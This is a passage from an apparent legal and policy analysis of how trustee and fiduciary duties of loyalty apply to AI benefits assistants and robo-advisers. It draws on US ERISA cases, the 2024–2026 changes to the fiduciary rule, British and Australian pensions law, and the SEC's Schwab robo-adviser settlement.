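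Under *Pegram*, a conflict of interest can harm a member without breaching ERISA if it affects a decision that the law does not treat as fiduciary. But this gives an employer little freedom over a benefits assistant, because explaining a plan to its members is an ordinary part of running it. A company that thinks its health plan is too expensive can offer a cheaper one next year, but it can't keep offering the generous plan and tell the assistant to talk members out of it.

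### Varity v. Howe

*Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996) concerned an employer that also administered its employees' benefit plan. The employer was Massey-Ferguson, a farm equipment maker owned by Varity. In the mid-1980s, some of Massey-Ferguson's divisions were losing money, and Varity decided to move them into a new company, Massey Combines, under a scheme it called Project Sunshine. If the new company failed, its debts would be eliminated, including the promises to pay employees' medical and other non-pension benefits.

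Varity could have ended those benefits openly, but it tried to persuade employees to change employers voluntarily, which would release Massey-Ferguson from its promises. Managers called employees to a special meeting and gave them a side-by-side comparison of their benefits, a set of questions and answers, a letter and a videotaped message from the new company's president. Varity used this material to present a hopeful picture of the new company and to tell employees that their benefits would stay the same.

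Massey Combines was insolvent on the day it began, with a negative net worth of $46 million hidden in its accounts, and Varity knew that it had misrepresented the company. About 1,500 employees agreed to move to Massey Combines. Varity also made the new company responsible for its obligations to some 4,000 retired workers, without asking or telling them. Massey Combines lost $88 million in its first year and was in receivership by the end of its second. Its employees and retirees lost their non-pension benefits.

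Varity argued that it had spoken only as an employer discussing its business prospects, but the Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Employees could reasonably have believed that the company was speaking as their plan's administrator as well as their employer, because it had used detailed information about benefits to help them decide whether to stay in the plan. Deceiving members to save the employer money was not acting solely in the members' interest. The court also allowed the employees to seek relief for themselves rather than only for the plan, and they regained their places in the old plan.

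Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the majority had treated ordinary business communication as plan administration. An employer that talks about its future will often say something that affects benefits, and it might say less if every optimistic remark could lead to a lawsuit. This worry is reasonable for a chief executive's speech to investors, but much weaker when the company puts the remark in a document about benefits and gives it to people deciding whether to keep those benefits.

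An assistant makes it harder to tell whether a company is speaking as employer or as plan administrator. When a company is selling a division, an employee might ask, "Will my health cover be safe if I move?" The assistant searches the benefits documents, finds reassuring answers written by the team handling the sale, and replies that nothing will change. The employee has asked the plan's own help service and can't know who wrote the passage it relied on. If the managers who supplied that passage know that the buyer will cancel the cover, they have misled the employee as Varity misled its employees, but through an assistant instead of at a meeting.

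The law is less clear when a false reassurance is an honest mistake. Varity's managers knew the truth, so the court did not have to decide whether such a mistake breaches the duty. But Langbein cites another 1996 case, about the Unisys savings plan, in which an appeals court required ERISA fiduciaries "to convey complete and accurate information" when they speak to members about benefits. An administrator who lets an assistant discuss future benefits without controlling which documents it uses may therefore breach the duty of loyalty, the duty of prudence or both.

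### "Is a better offer coming?"

Employees close to retirement often ask whether to wait. Companies that want to reduce their workforce sometimes offer extra money or a bigger pension to people who retire early, and someone who retires a month before the offer may get neither.

In early 1990, employees at Philadelphia Electric asked the company's benefits counsellors whether an early-retirement offer was planned. The counsellors said they knew of none. Some employees retired, and the company announced such an offer later that year. In *Fischer v. Philadelphia Electric Co.* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a plan administrator may not make a material misrepresentation when answering this question. A statement is material if it is substantially likely to mislead a reasonable employee into a poor decision about when to retire. The court also held that the company could not avoid liability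 by keeping the counsellors uninformed, since employees relied on them for this kind of information.

But the company did not have to disclose every idea. When the case returned in 1996, the court held that an offer is under "serious consideration" once senior managers with the power to approve it are discussing a specific proposal with the aim of carrying it out. Collecting figures and comparing options is not enough. The court wanted managers to be free to explore ideas. Disclosing every early discussion would also hurt employees who delayed retirement for offers that never came.

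Other appeals courts have been less willing to treat serious consideration as a firm dividing line. In *Ballone v. Eastman Kodak* (1997), employees said Kodak had assured them that no better offer would come for years. The court held that a false assurance could breach the duty even if the company was not seriously considering a better offer at the time. *Martinez v. Schlumberger* (2003) took a similar approach to false statements. It confirmed that an employer does not have to reveal whether it is thinking of changing a plan, but must tell the truth if it chooses to discuss the subject.

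A benefits assistant is in much the same position as the Philadelphia Electric counsellors. Suppose a 61-year-old employee asks, "Will there be a retirement package this year?" The human resources department has approved a draft and the board will vote on it next week, but the assistant's documents contain nothing about it. The possible replies differ a good deal:

| Reply | Problem |
|---|---|
| "No package is planned." | False, and likely to make the employee retire too soon |
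| "There is no information about a package." | True of the documents, but the employee may read it as "no" |
| "This assistant can't see management's plans, so it can't tell you whether an offer is being considered." | Accurate, but the employee still needs to know what is at stake and where to ask |

The last reply is the best starting point. A good assistant would add that retiring now may rule the employee out of a later offer, and would pass the question to someone in the benefits office who can answer it honestly or openly decline to. It should not say that waiting is the right choice, because there may never be an offer.

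The *Fischer* decisions also suggest that an employer can't solve the problem by keeping sensitive plans out of the assistant's documents. There are good reasons to keep such plans confidential, but leaving them out protects members only if the assistant makes clear what information it lacks.

### Facts the member did not ask for

A member can ask the wrong question because they don't know a better one exists. Ordinary trust law used to expect beneficiaries to ask for information unless the trustee had a conflict of interest. Langbein shows that the law has since moved toward requiring trustees to offer it unasked. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law published in 2000, trustees must keep beneficiaries reasonably informed of the facts they need to protect their interests. Langbein also quotes Judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1918 warning that a beneficiary "may be betrayed by silence as well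 as by the spoken word".

ERISA requires plans to hand out certain documents, but its text contains no general duty to volunteer other information. In *Varity*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether fiduciaries have such a duty. Lower courts have recognized one in some cases, often when an administrator knew enough about a member's situation to see that silence would do harm.

In *Eddy v. Colonial Life Insurance* (1990), a man with HIV whose employer's group health policy was ending phoned the insurer to ask whether he could keep his cover. The insurer told him he couldn't, although he had the right to convert the group policy into an individual one. The two sides disagreed about whether he had asked to "convert" his cover or to "continue" it. The court held that once the insurer knew his situation, it had to tell him about his options, whichever word he had used.

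This matters for assistants because members write so little, as Ford's experience with PensionsChat shows. An assistant that answers each question literally would often fail people like Eddy, even if everything it said was true. The duty is strongest where the member has revealed a specific problem, the missing fact is important and a deadline is close. For example, a member whose medical claim has been refused needs to know about the right to appeal. It would be harder to argue that ERISA requires an assistant to tell every employee that they could save more, although mentioning the employer's matching contribution would take almost no effort.

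Giving members more information doesn't always help them. Boxx points out that professional trustees often send statements so long and complicated that an ordinary beneficiary can't understand them. Similarly, if an assistant attached fifteen warnings to every answer, the member might miss the one that mattered, even if the warnings satisfied the assistant's lawyers.

### Britain and Australia

Trust law binds British pension trustees directly. The best-known case on their loyalty, *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), concerned the coal miners' pension scheme. The National Coal Board and the National Union of Mineworkers each appointed five of the ten trustees, and the union's five included its president, Arthur Scargill. The union's trustees refused to approve an investment plan unless it stopped putting new money overseas and excluded industries that competed with coal. They believed this would help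 the coal industry and, through it, the miners.

Sir Robert Megarry ruled against them. Trustees must act in the best interests of the beneficiaries, which normally means their best financial interests when a trust exists to provide financial benefits. Many people who depended on the scheme were pensioners, widows and children with no mining job to protect. Trustees could hold strong political views, but they had to put them aside when they invested the money. Megarry allowed rare exceptions, such as when all the beneficiaries were adults who objected on moral grounds to a particular kind of investment.

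*Cowan* extends the question of loyalty beyond personal profit, since Scargill and his colleagues did not stand to make money from their policy. A pension scheme's assistant would raise the same objection if it nudged members toward funds that supported the sponsor's industry or the trustees' favourite cause, even if nobody earned a fee.

British law is less demanding about advising individual members, and trustees do not generally have to tell each person which option to choose. Employers sometimes have to point out that an option exists. In *Scally v Southern Health and Social Services Board* (1991), doctors in Northern Ireland had a limited time to buy extra years of pension on good terms, but their employers had not told them. The House of Lords held that the doctors' contracts required the employers to take reasonable steps to inform them of this right, because they could not have been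 expected to discover it themselves. This duty comes from the employment contract rather than from trusteeship, so which duty applies can depend on whether the employer or the trustees run the assistant.

Since July 2021, Australian law has required the trustees of large pension funds to act in members' "best financial interests". The government added the word "financial" after criticism of funds' spending on things like advertising and sponsorship. If the regulator seeks a civil penalty for a breach, the trustee has to produce evidence that it met the duty. This rule resembles Langbein's rebuttable presumption, but it applies even where the trustee has no conflict of interest. A fund that pays for an AI assistant out of members' money should therefore be able to show why it expects members to be better off.

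Under a separate Australian rule, a trustee whose duties to members conflict with its own interests or its duties to someone else must give priority to the members. Unlike the traditional sole-interest rule, this rule allows for conflicts and specifies how to resolve them. The word "financial" in Australia's duty to act in members' best financial interests makes that test easier to measure, but it can exclude things that members care about. For example, a retired couple may sensibly accept a smaller total income in return for one that is simple and never changes.

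### Loyalty to more than one member

A trustee with a hundred thousand members can't treat the person asking a question as the only beneficiary. In *Cowan*, Megarry described trustees as "holding the scales impartially between different classes of beneficiaries", including those who will draw a pension in the future. The Supreme Court made the related point in *Varity* that a fiduciary has to preserve money for later claims as well as present ones. Refusing a benefit that the plan doesn't cover can therefore be loyal to the other beneficiaries.

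Trustees can be impartial and still give some members more than others. In *Edge v Pensions Ombudsman* (1999), the trustees of a British scheme with a surplus used it to improve benefits for members still at work and to reduce contributions, but gave nothing extra to existing pensioners. The Court of Appeal upheld their decision. Trustees may favour one group if they use their power for its proper purpose, consider the relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones. Australian law similarly requires fund trustees to act fairly between classes of members and within each class.

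The duty of loyalty limits what an assistant can do for an individual member. If an underfunded scheme is about to reduce its transfer payments, the assistant should tell a member who asks about a transfer how the current amount compares with the promised pension, and mention any reduction the trustees have announced. It should not urge selected members to leave before the announcement. Giving everyone the same facts is fair to those who stay and doesn't require hiding anything a member is entitled to know.

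When a member disputes a decision about their own benefits, however, telling them how to appeal does not unfairly take money from other members, because a successful appeal pays only what the plan had promised. An administrator can protect the plan's money by deciding appeals correctly, without making the appeals process hard to find.

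## When does an assistant's answer bring legal duties with it?

The duty of loyalty binds only fiduciaries, so it protects a member only when a fiduciary is responsible for the assistant's answer. ERISA defines a fiduciary by what a person does, whatever their job title. People become fiduciaries if they exercise discretion over how a plan runs, control its money, or give investment advice about that money for a fee. A company can therefore be a fiduciary for one of its assistant's answers and not for the next, even in the same conversation.

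### The five-part test

In 1975, the US Department of Labor, which enforces ERISA, issued a regulation that defines investment advice narrowly. The law firm Proskauer divides the definition into five elements. A person gives investment advice only if that person:

1. advises on the value of securities or other property, or recommends investing in, buying or selling them
2. does so on a regular basis
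3. acts under a mutual agreement, arrangement or understanding
4. under that understanding, gives advice that will serve as a primary basis for investment decisions
5. fits the advice to the particular needs of the plan or investor

The person must also receive a fee or other compensation, directly or indirectly. Under the regulation, which the Department of Labor's *Retirement Security Rule* (2026) sets out in full, people who can buy and sell for the plan at their own discretion need to meet only the first element.

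Suppose a 45-year-old with $200,000 in a 401(k) gets three replies from a recordkeeper's assistant.

| Element | "The plan adds 50 cents per dollar you save, up to 6% of pay." | "Someone retiring in 20 years might hold 70% shares and 30% bonds." | "Roll your balance into this account." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment recommendation | No | No, while it describes a typical saver | Yes in everyday speech, but generally not under the Department's reading |
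| Regular basis | Doesn't matter | Possible if the member keeps asking | Unlikely, since most members do this once per job |
| Mutual understanding | Doesn't matter | Depends on the terms and the marketing | Depends on the terms and the marketing |
| A primary basis for decisions | Doesn't matter | Possible | Likely if the member has no other adviser |
| Fitted to the member | No | No | Likely if the assistant can see the account |
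| Usual result | Plan information | Education | No fiduciary duty, unless the firm is already a plan fiduciary |

The model portfolio can turn into advice in a few steps. If the member replies, "I can take some risk, so which funds should I pick?" and the assistant names two, it has made a recommendation tailored to the member.

The "regular basis" element is the hardest to apply to software. An assistant is available every day, but a particular member may ask it about investments only once. A court could look at the whole service, which runs for years under a contract, or it could count one member's conversations, which would make the firm's duties depend on how often that member logged in.

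The mutual understanding doesn't have to be in writing. A firm can tell members in its terms of use not to rely on the assistant, but that disclaimer carries less weight if the firm also advertises personalised recommendations. The advice must be a primary basis for the decision but need not be the only one, so it can count even if the member also reads a newspaper column or asks a colleague. An assistant connected to the member's records can easily meet the fifth element, because it has their age, balance and contributions before they type anything.

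A recordkeeper that earns a managed-account fee clearly receives compensation. An employer usually gets no fee for advising its staff, so it rarely becomes a fiduciary under this test, though it may already be one because it runs the plan.

### One-off rollover suggestions

An assistant's answer about a rollover can be worth the most to the payer, as TIAA's managed accounts showed, but the test is unlikely to cover it. In the Deseret opinion, a 2005 letter to Deseret Mutual Benefit Administrators, the Department of Labor took the view that advising a member to withdraw money from a plan is not investment advice, even when the adviser also recommends where to invest it.

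The Department spent much of the next two decades trying to widen the definition. According to Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026), the Department proposed a new rule in 2010 and withdrew it a year later, and a federal appeals court struck down its next version in 2018. In 2020, the Department tried to reinterpret the old test instead. Under this reading, a first rollover recommendation could meet the "regular basis" element if the adviser expected to keep giving advice on the new account (Groom Law Group, 2026). Courts rejected this interpretation in 2023 and 2025.

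The Department's 2024 rule would have gone further by covering even a single recommendation to a member. It would have applied if the adviser regularly made investment recommendations as part of their business, even if not to that member, and a reasonable investor would think the recommendation reflected the investor's own needs and best interest.

Two federal courts in Texas blocked the rule in July 2024, before it took effect. The Department abandoned its appeal in November 2025, and the courts vacated (cancelled) the rule on 12 and 17 March 2026. The Department then restored the 1975 text to the federal regulations, effective 20 April, and later revived the Deseret opinion.

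The Deseret opinion generally protects only people who are not already plan fiduciaries, according to Mercer's *DOL revives narrower definition of fiduciary investment advice* (2026). In the letter, the Department warned that an existing fiduciary who answers a member's questions about taking money out must act prudently and solely in the member's interest. RIA Compliance Consultants' *Rollover Compliance After the Vacatur of the DOL’s 2024 Fiduciary Rule* (2026) adds that a firm already advising a plan or its members is much more likely to meet the five-part test when it recommends a rollover.

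Two assistants can therefore make the same suggestion when only one of the firms behind them owes the member a duty of loyalty. A firm that manages the member's account inside the plan would generally be a fiduciary, but one that only keeps the records might not be, and the member would have trouble telling them apart. Mercer warns sponsors that vendors that once accepted fiduciary status for rollover recommendations may now decline it.

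The court rulings made it easier for a firm to avoid becoming a fiduciary, but harder for one whose chatbot does give fiduciary advice to accept pay that varies with that advice. Fiduciary advisers generally need an exemption to accept such pay. The main one, PTE 2020-02, excludes employers that advise their own workers. It also excludes advice that software gives without any personal interaction with a human professional. The Department's 2024 amendments would have opened it to software-only advice, but the courts vacated them too. A firm that gives such advice might instead use the computer-model exemption, which requires independent certification and a yearly audit.

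### The dispute over the 2024 rule

Opponents of the 2024 rule argued that a salesperson is not a fiduciary. Daniel Aronowitz, who heads the Department of Labor's benefits agency, said the rule wrongly covered brokers and insurance agents "when there was not a relationship of trust and confidence" (Department of Labor, 2026). He pointed out that the SEC and the states already regulate them. Since 2019, SEC rules have required brokers to act in a customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. Industry groups also wanted the rules to stop changing with each administration, and some warned that the 2024 rule would hurt their business.

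Tim Hauser, a senior official who retired from the Department in December 2025 after almost 35 years, told Bloomberg Government that insurance agents should not be able to present themselves as investment professionals while avoiding ERISA's obligations. He called 1975 "a hugely different world". The 401(k) did not yet exist, and professional managers invested most workplace pension money. Today a member may move their life savings based on one recommendation, which usually falls outside the test because the test requires advice on a "regular basis".

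Hauser's argument is especially strong for an assistant on a plan's own website. The member's employer provided the assistant, and it already answers the member's questions about the plan, which is much closer to a relationship of trust than a phone call from an unknown insurance agent. But the opponents won the argument about what the existing law means, and the Department says it has no current plans to write another rule. Members therefore can't count on ERISA to protect them from a biased rollover suggestion if the firm that makes it isn't already a fiduciary.

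### Education or advice?

Employers and their vendors can also help members with investments without becoming investment-advice fiduciaries. In Interpretive Bulletin 96-1, issued in 1996, the Department of Labor listed four kinds of help that it treats as education:

- information about the plan, including the benefits of joining it and saving more
- general information about investing, such as how risk relates to return
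- model portfolios for hypothetical people of different ages and attitudes to risk
- interactive tools that help members estimate their retirement needs and compare mixes of investments

The last two have conditions. A model must rest on generally accepted investment theory and come with a statement of its main assumptions. If it names a particular fund in the plan, members must also be told that the plan may offer similar funds and where to find out about them. Members must be reminded to consider their other savings and income. An interactive tool must have an objective link between the information a member enters and the mix of investments it produces.

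These conditions suit a calculator better than a language model. A deployer can publish a calculator's formula and test whether two members who enter the same figures get the same result. A language model may give them different answers because one sounded more worried than the other. An assistant with a separate calculator, like InvestStream's, can meet the conditions more easily than a language model alone.

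The boundary is less clear for people who have already retired. When the Department wrote the 2024 rule, it indicated it would treat some information about annuities and regular withdrawals as education. Mercer notes that the Department has not said whether it still takes that view under the 1975 test. The uncertainty matters for assistants aimed at people near retirement, such as Vanguard's.

Education can still be biased. A recordkeeper could illustrate every model portfolio with its own expensive funds, and add the required notice about alternatives, without becoming an investment-advice fiduciary. But if the plan's administrator approved the material, the administrator's own duty of loyalty would apply.

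### Clerical tasks and health questions

Most questions to a benefits assistant aren't about investments. For those questions, whether a fiduciary is responsible for the answer depends on whether giving it involves discretion. In Interpretive Bulletin 75-8, the Department listed tasks that don't make someone a fiduciary if that person only follows rules and procedures set by others. The list includes applying eligibility rules, calculating benefits, processing claims, and advising members of their rights and options under the plan.

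Much of what a benefits assistant does is clerical. If the administrator decides that employees can join the plan after 90 days and a vendor's assistant repeats this, the vendor has done clerical work. The vendor's role is less clear when the rules are ambiguous. Suppose a plan covers "dependent children" and a member asks about a stepchild who lives with the family half the time. A clerk would pass the question to a supervisor. A language model may instead answer based on one interpretation, and if the administrator routinely lets such answers stand, the vendor has in practice been interpreting the plan. To keep the vendor's role clerical, the assistant should send such questions to someone with authority to answer them.

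The five-part test rarely applies to health cover, because choosing a surgeon or a deductible isn't an investment decision. ALEX's health plan recommendations are therefore usually outside the test, even if the employer saves money when employees follow them. Health savings accounts are an exception, because members can often invest the money in them. The tax code applies its own version of the test to advice about that money.

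Members have stronger protection when a plan decides a claim. The Supreme Court treated these decisions as fiduciary acts in *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), and a plan that refuses a claim must give its reasons and explain how to appeal. But a member has to file a claim under the plan's procedures to get this protection, and a casual question generally doesn't count. If a member asks whether the plan covers a knee operation and the assistant incorrectly replies "no", the member may never file a claim and so never receive the notice about appeals. It would be safer for the assistant to say that its answer is not a decision on a claim and explain how to get one.

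### Who holds the duty?

ERISA places duties on people and organisations, not on software. An employer or committee that runs the plan does not lose its fiduciary status by letting an assistant answer members' questions.

A vendor becomes a fiduciary if it gives investment advice for a fee or has real discretion over the plan. Many vendors state in their contracts that they are not fiduciaries, but a court will also look at what they do. The company that trained the language model is less likely to be a fiduciary, since it usually sells a general-purpose product and has no role in the plan.

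Whoever chooses the vendor also has a duty. In Bulletin 96-1, the Department said that a fiduciary must act prudently and solely in members' interest when selecting a provider of education or advice and when deciding whether to keep it. *How Will AI Shock Retirement Plans and Their Fiduciaries?* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) says that plan committees, which once asked mainly whether a vendor was competent and reasonably priced, must now also ask whether its system is "explainable, auditable, and appropriately bounded". Small employers can hand most of the work to a pooled plan, which serves many companies, but they remain responsible for choosing and monitoring its provider.

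This duty doesn't make the committee liable for every mistake. If the committee investigated the vendor carefully and checked a reasonable sample of answers, it may have met the duty even though one member received bad advice. If the vendor is not a fiduciary, that member may have nobody to sue under ERISA. A committee can reduce this risk by requiring the vendor to accept fiduciary status in writing for the recommendations its assistant makes.

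### When the answer is wrong

Suppose an assistant tells a member that she will get $3,000 a month if she retires at 62. She resigns, then learns that the plan's formula gives her only $2,600. An ordinary claim for benefits will probably fail because courts enforce the terms of the plan, not the assistant's description of them.

The Supreme Court dealt with a similar conflict in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011). CIGNA had replaced its traditional pension with a plan that gave each employee a notional account. It told employees that the new plan would "significantly enhance" its retirement programme, but the change left many of them worse off. The court held that even the summary ERISA requires only describes the plan, so employees couldn't enforce it as though it were the plan. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to a chatbot's reply.

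But the court also said that a different part of ERISA may let judges rewrite plan terms in cases of fraud, or order a fiduciary to pay for harm caused by a breach of duty. The trial judge later rewrote CIGNA's plan in the employees' favour. A member who received one mistaken estimate would have a harder case, because rewriting a plan generally requires fraud or a shared mistake. Courts also disagree about compensation. In *Rose v. PSA Airlines* (2023), a federal appeals court held that this part of ERISA does not allow the kind of monetary award described in *Amara*.

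In *Kenseth v. Dean Health Plan*, Deborah Kenseth phoned her health insurer before an operation in 2005, and a representative told her that the plan would cover it after a $300 payment. The insurer later refused to pay because the operation was connected to earlier weight-loss surgery, which left her with bills of more than $77,000. In 2010, a federal appeals court said that an employee's honest mistake was not enough to show a breach of fiduciary duty. But it said the insurer could still have breached its duty, because it had invited members to phone with questions without warning them that they couldn't rely on the answers or telling them how to get a binding one. In 2013, the same court held that she could seek money if she proved the breach.

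The case gives deployers a good reason to add a warning, which should help the member avoid a loss as well as limit liability. "This is an estimate, so ask the pension office for a written figure before you resign" is more useful than "This chatbot may make mistakes" because it tells the member how to check the answer before acting on it. The warning should appear beside the answer, since few people remember a welcome message by the time they ask about their pension. ERISA generally voids agreements that try to relieve fiduciaries of their responsibilities, so a deployer can't remove the duty through its terms of use.

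*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, gives a simpler answer. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a relative's death. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund and suggested the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

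The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812, including interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply easily to a pension website whose chatbot contradicts the scheme booklet. The main obstacle in the United States is that ERISA overrides many state-law claims, often including claims that an administrator carelessly misdescribed a plan. An American worker who loses part of a pension because of a chatbot's mistake may therefore have a more complicated claim than an airline passenger in British Columbia who was misled by one.

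### Britain's guidance boundary

In Britain, firms generally need authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to advise people on particular investments. For most authorised firms, the regulated activity is making a personal recommendation, which is one they present as suitable for the customer or base on the customer's circumstances. A single such recommendation is enough to count as advice rather than guidance, because British law has no equivalent of the American "regular basis" requirement.

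In Britain, the first two sample replies would therefore normally be guidance, while the third, "transfer your pension into this account", would probably be regulated advice. If a member wants to give up a defined benefit pension worth more than £30,000 for a pension account, trustees must also check that the member has taken advice from an authorised adviser, and a chatbot's explanation does not count. But a member's rights in an occupational pension scheme aren't a regulated investment, so employers have more freedom to encourage people to join a scheme or pay in more.

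Many people don't pay for advice, and firms worry that anything more useful than general guidance could count as regulated advice. The FCA introduced targeted support in April 2026 to fill this gap. An authorised firm can group customers with similar needs and offer each group a "ready-made suggestion". For example, it could suggest a lower withdrawal rate to people who are likely to run out of money. The firm needs specific permission, must have good reason to expect the suggestion to leave people in the group better off, and must explain that the suggestion isn't individual advice.

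A pension provider's assistant could deliver these suggestions, but a language model tends to adapt its reply to everything the member has mentioned. If it changes the suggestion meant for a group because one member has a sick husband and a small mortgage, the firm may have given a personal recommendation. Trustees who lack FCA authorisation would need an authorised firm to provide the service. Conflicts of interest can still arise under targeted support, since a firm doesn't have to compare its own products with everything else on the market.

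### The Pensions Regulator's plan and guidance

The Pensions Regulator, which oversees British workplace schemes, stated in its AI plan of May 2026 that trustees remain accountable for decisions and outcomes when they delegate work to administrators or advisers. It expects trustees to know where their schemes use AI, test it before launch and keep monitoring it afterwards. In its press release, *TPR clarifies expectations for responsible use of AI in workplace pensions* (2026), the regulator promised more detailed guidance later in the year.

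The regulator published that guidance on 29 October, as Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance for schemes on how to use AI* (2026) reported. It explains how trustees' existing duties apply to AI and does not create separate rules. Tapper's *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own* (2026) reproduces the guidance's seven principles. Under these principles, trustees should start from a real problem, stay responsible for outsourced work, consider what members need to understand when AI affects them, plan for AI failures, and make sure that outcomes comply with the scheme's rules.

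None of the seven principles mentions conflicts of interest. Trustees still have a duty of loyalty under trust law, but a board that used the principles as a checklist could approve an accurate, secure and well-monitored assistant without asking who gains from its suggestions.

Paul McGlone of the consulting firm Aon, quoted in Actuarial Post's *Responses to TPRs AI guidance*, said that in his firm's experience no scheme could yet claim to do everything in the Pensions Regulator's AI guidance. Addleshaw Goddard's *Pensions Regulator AI plan* (2026) warns that trustees' contracts with service providers may barely mention AI, and recommends considering a clause that requires providers to keep trustees informed about its use. An industry group convened by the regulator launched a practical guide for trustees on 24 November, according to Professional Pensions' *TPR-convened working group sets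 out practical guide to AI for trustees* (2026).

### Australia's advice reforms

Australian law separates general advice from personal advice. Advice is personal if the provider has considered the customer's goals, finances or needs, or if a reasonable person might expect it to have done so. A provider that gives personal advice to ordinary customers must act in the customers' best interests and put those interests ahead of its own.

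The High Court applied this test in *Westpac Securities Administration v ASIC* (2021), a case about phone calls very similar to the sample rollover reply. Westpac's staff called customers and encouraged them to combine their pension accounts in the one they held with Westpac's group. The campaign brought in about A$650 million. Staff told customers that the calls provided only general advice, but they also asked about each customer's reasons for combining accounts and used the answers to encourage a transfer. The court held that this was personal advice. An assistant that asks "What matters most to you?" and then recommends a transfer could also be giving personal advice, even if its disclaimer says otherwise.

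Pension funds can give some personal advice and spread the cost across all members, as long as the advice concerns the member's interest in that fund. They can't spread the cost of ongoing advice or of advice on whether to combine accounts from different funds. The second restriction prevents a fund from using its members' money to pay for the kind of campaign Westpac ran.

Many Australians retire without advice, so the government has been trying to let funds help more people. A 2024 law clarified how funds can use a member's own account to pay for advice the member requests. In March 2025, the government published draft legislation that would let funds send targeted prompts to groups of members, such as people nearing retirement who still hold all their savings in an account that pays no income. The draft would also clarify which topics a fund can cover in advice that all members pay for,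 and let the fund consider more of a member's circumstances, such as a partner's finances.

These prompts resemble Britain's targeted support, and both raise the same problem for a chatbot. A fund could write a prompt for 50,000 people and have an adviser check it before sending it. But once a member replies with details of their own circumstances, the assistant has to keep to the approved text, pass the member to a licensed adviser, or give an answer for which the fund accepts the full duties of personal advice.

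## What have regulators done about conflicts built into automated advice?

Regulators' longest experience of biased advice software comes from robo-advisers, online services that use algorithms to choose and manage a customer's investments with little or no human help. Most of these services are for ordinary investors rather than members of a workplace plan, and they don't usually hold conversations. But a firm that runs one has much the same power as the deployer of a benefits assistant because it sets up the software before customers use it, and it may earn more from some recommendations than from others.

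### From questionnaire to portfolio

A robo-adviser starts with a questionnaire about the customer's age, income, goals and likely reaction to losses. The software turns the answers into a risk score, which determines the portfolio. A 30-year-old saving for retirement might get 90% shares and 10% bonds, while someone who needs the money in three years might get mostly bonds. The software buys the investments and trades from time to time to keep the mix on target.

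Many robo-advisers use Modern Portfolio Theory, which the economist Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952. It looks for the mix of investments with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. In a simple version, the software calculates a score for each possible mix:

score = E − (A/2) × V

Here E is the expected yearly return after fees, V is the variance of that return (a measure of how widely it swings), and A is the customer's dislike of risk, as measured by the questionnaire. The software recommends the mix with the highest score. Engineers call a formula like this an objective function.

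A firm could bias the formula by adding its own yearly income from each mix, R, multiplied by a weight, k:

score = E − (A/2) × V + k × R

Software might have to choose between two equally risky portfolios. One has an expected return of 5.2% a year and earns the firm 0.1%, while the other has an expected return of 5% and earns the firm 0.5%. If k is zero, the software picks the first portfolio. If k is 1, it picks the second, and a customer with $50,000 can expect to earn about $100 less a year.

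Firms can bias automated advice in their own favor without tampering with the formula. They can limit the product list to funds that pay them well, make their most profitable account the default, or fix the share of each portfolio that stays in cash. The software then finds the best portfolio within those limits, and someone who inspects the formula will find nothing wrong.

### Schwab Intelligent Portfolios

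The American broker Charles Schwab launched the robo-adviser Schwab Intelligent Portfolios in March 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees. Its portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of the customer's money in cash. Schwab moved this cash to its own bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid customers, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

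If B is the customer's balance, c the share in cash, l the rate at which the bank lends and i the rate it pays the customer, then:

bank's yearly income = B × c × (l − i)

If an account holds $50,000, with 20% of it in cash, a bank that lends out the cash at 3% and pays the customer 1% earns $200 a year. An advisory fee of 0.4% would bring in the same amount, but the $200 would not appear as a fee on any statement. The firm can double this income by doubling the share of the account held in cash.

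Schwab told customers that its bank earned income from the cash, but it misdescribed how it set the amount. In its disclosures, it attributed the amount to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology". The SEC found that Schwab had set the cash shares in advance to reach minimum revenue targets, as the law firm Manatt explains in *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors*. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the amount was "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab's own analysis showed that, under most market conditions, customers would make less money with this much cash at the same level of risk. In some conditions, the cash could reduce returns by about as much as a typical advisory fee.

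In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the findings. About $52 million was gains and interest, and $135 million was a penalty. The subsidiaries also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their policies on the robo-adviser's disclosures and advertising. Schwab said in a statement, quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million*, that it had dealt with the matter years earlier and had designed the service to give competitive returns and help customers through volatile markets.

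A large cash holding doesn't prove that a portfolio is biased, because cash softens a fall in the market. The strongest evidence against Schwab was its own comparison, which showed that customers could have earned more for the same risk. Customers couldn't have made that comparison from what Schwab told them, and suing was difficult too. Six days before the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action over the same product, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022).

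### Ally Invest

Ally Invest, part of the American financial group Ally Financial, began offering a similar account in September 2019. The account charged no advisory fee and held 30% of every customer's money in cash. For three years, Ally recommended it by default to people opening a robo-adviser account. Many of them were presumably beginners, since Ally had designed the marketing partly to attract novices.

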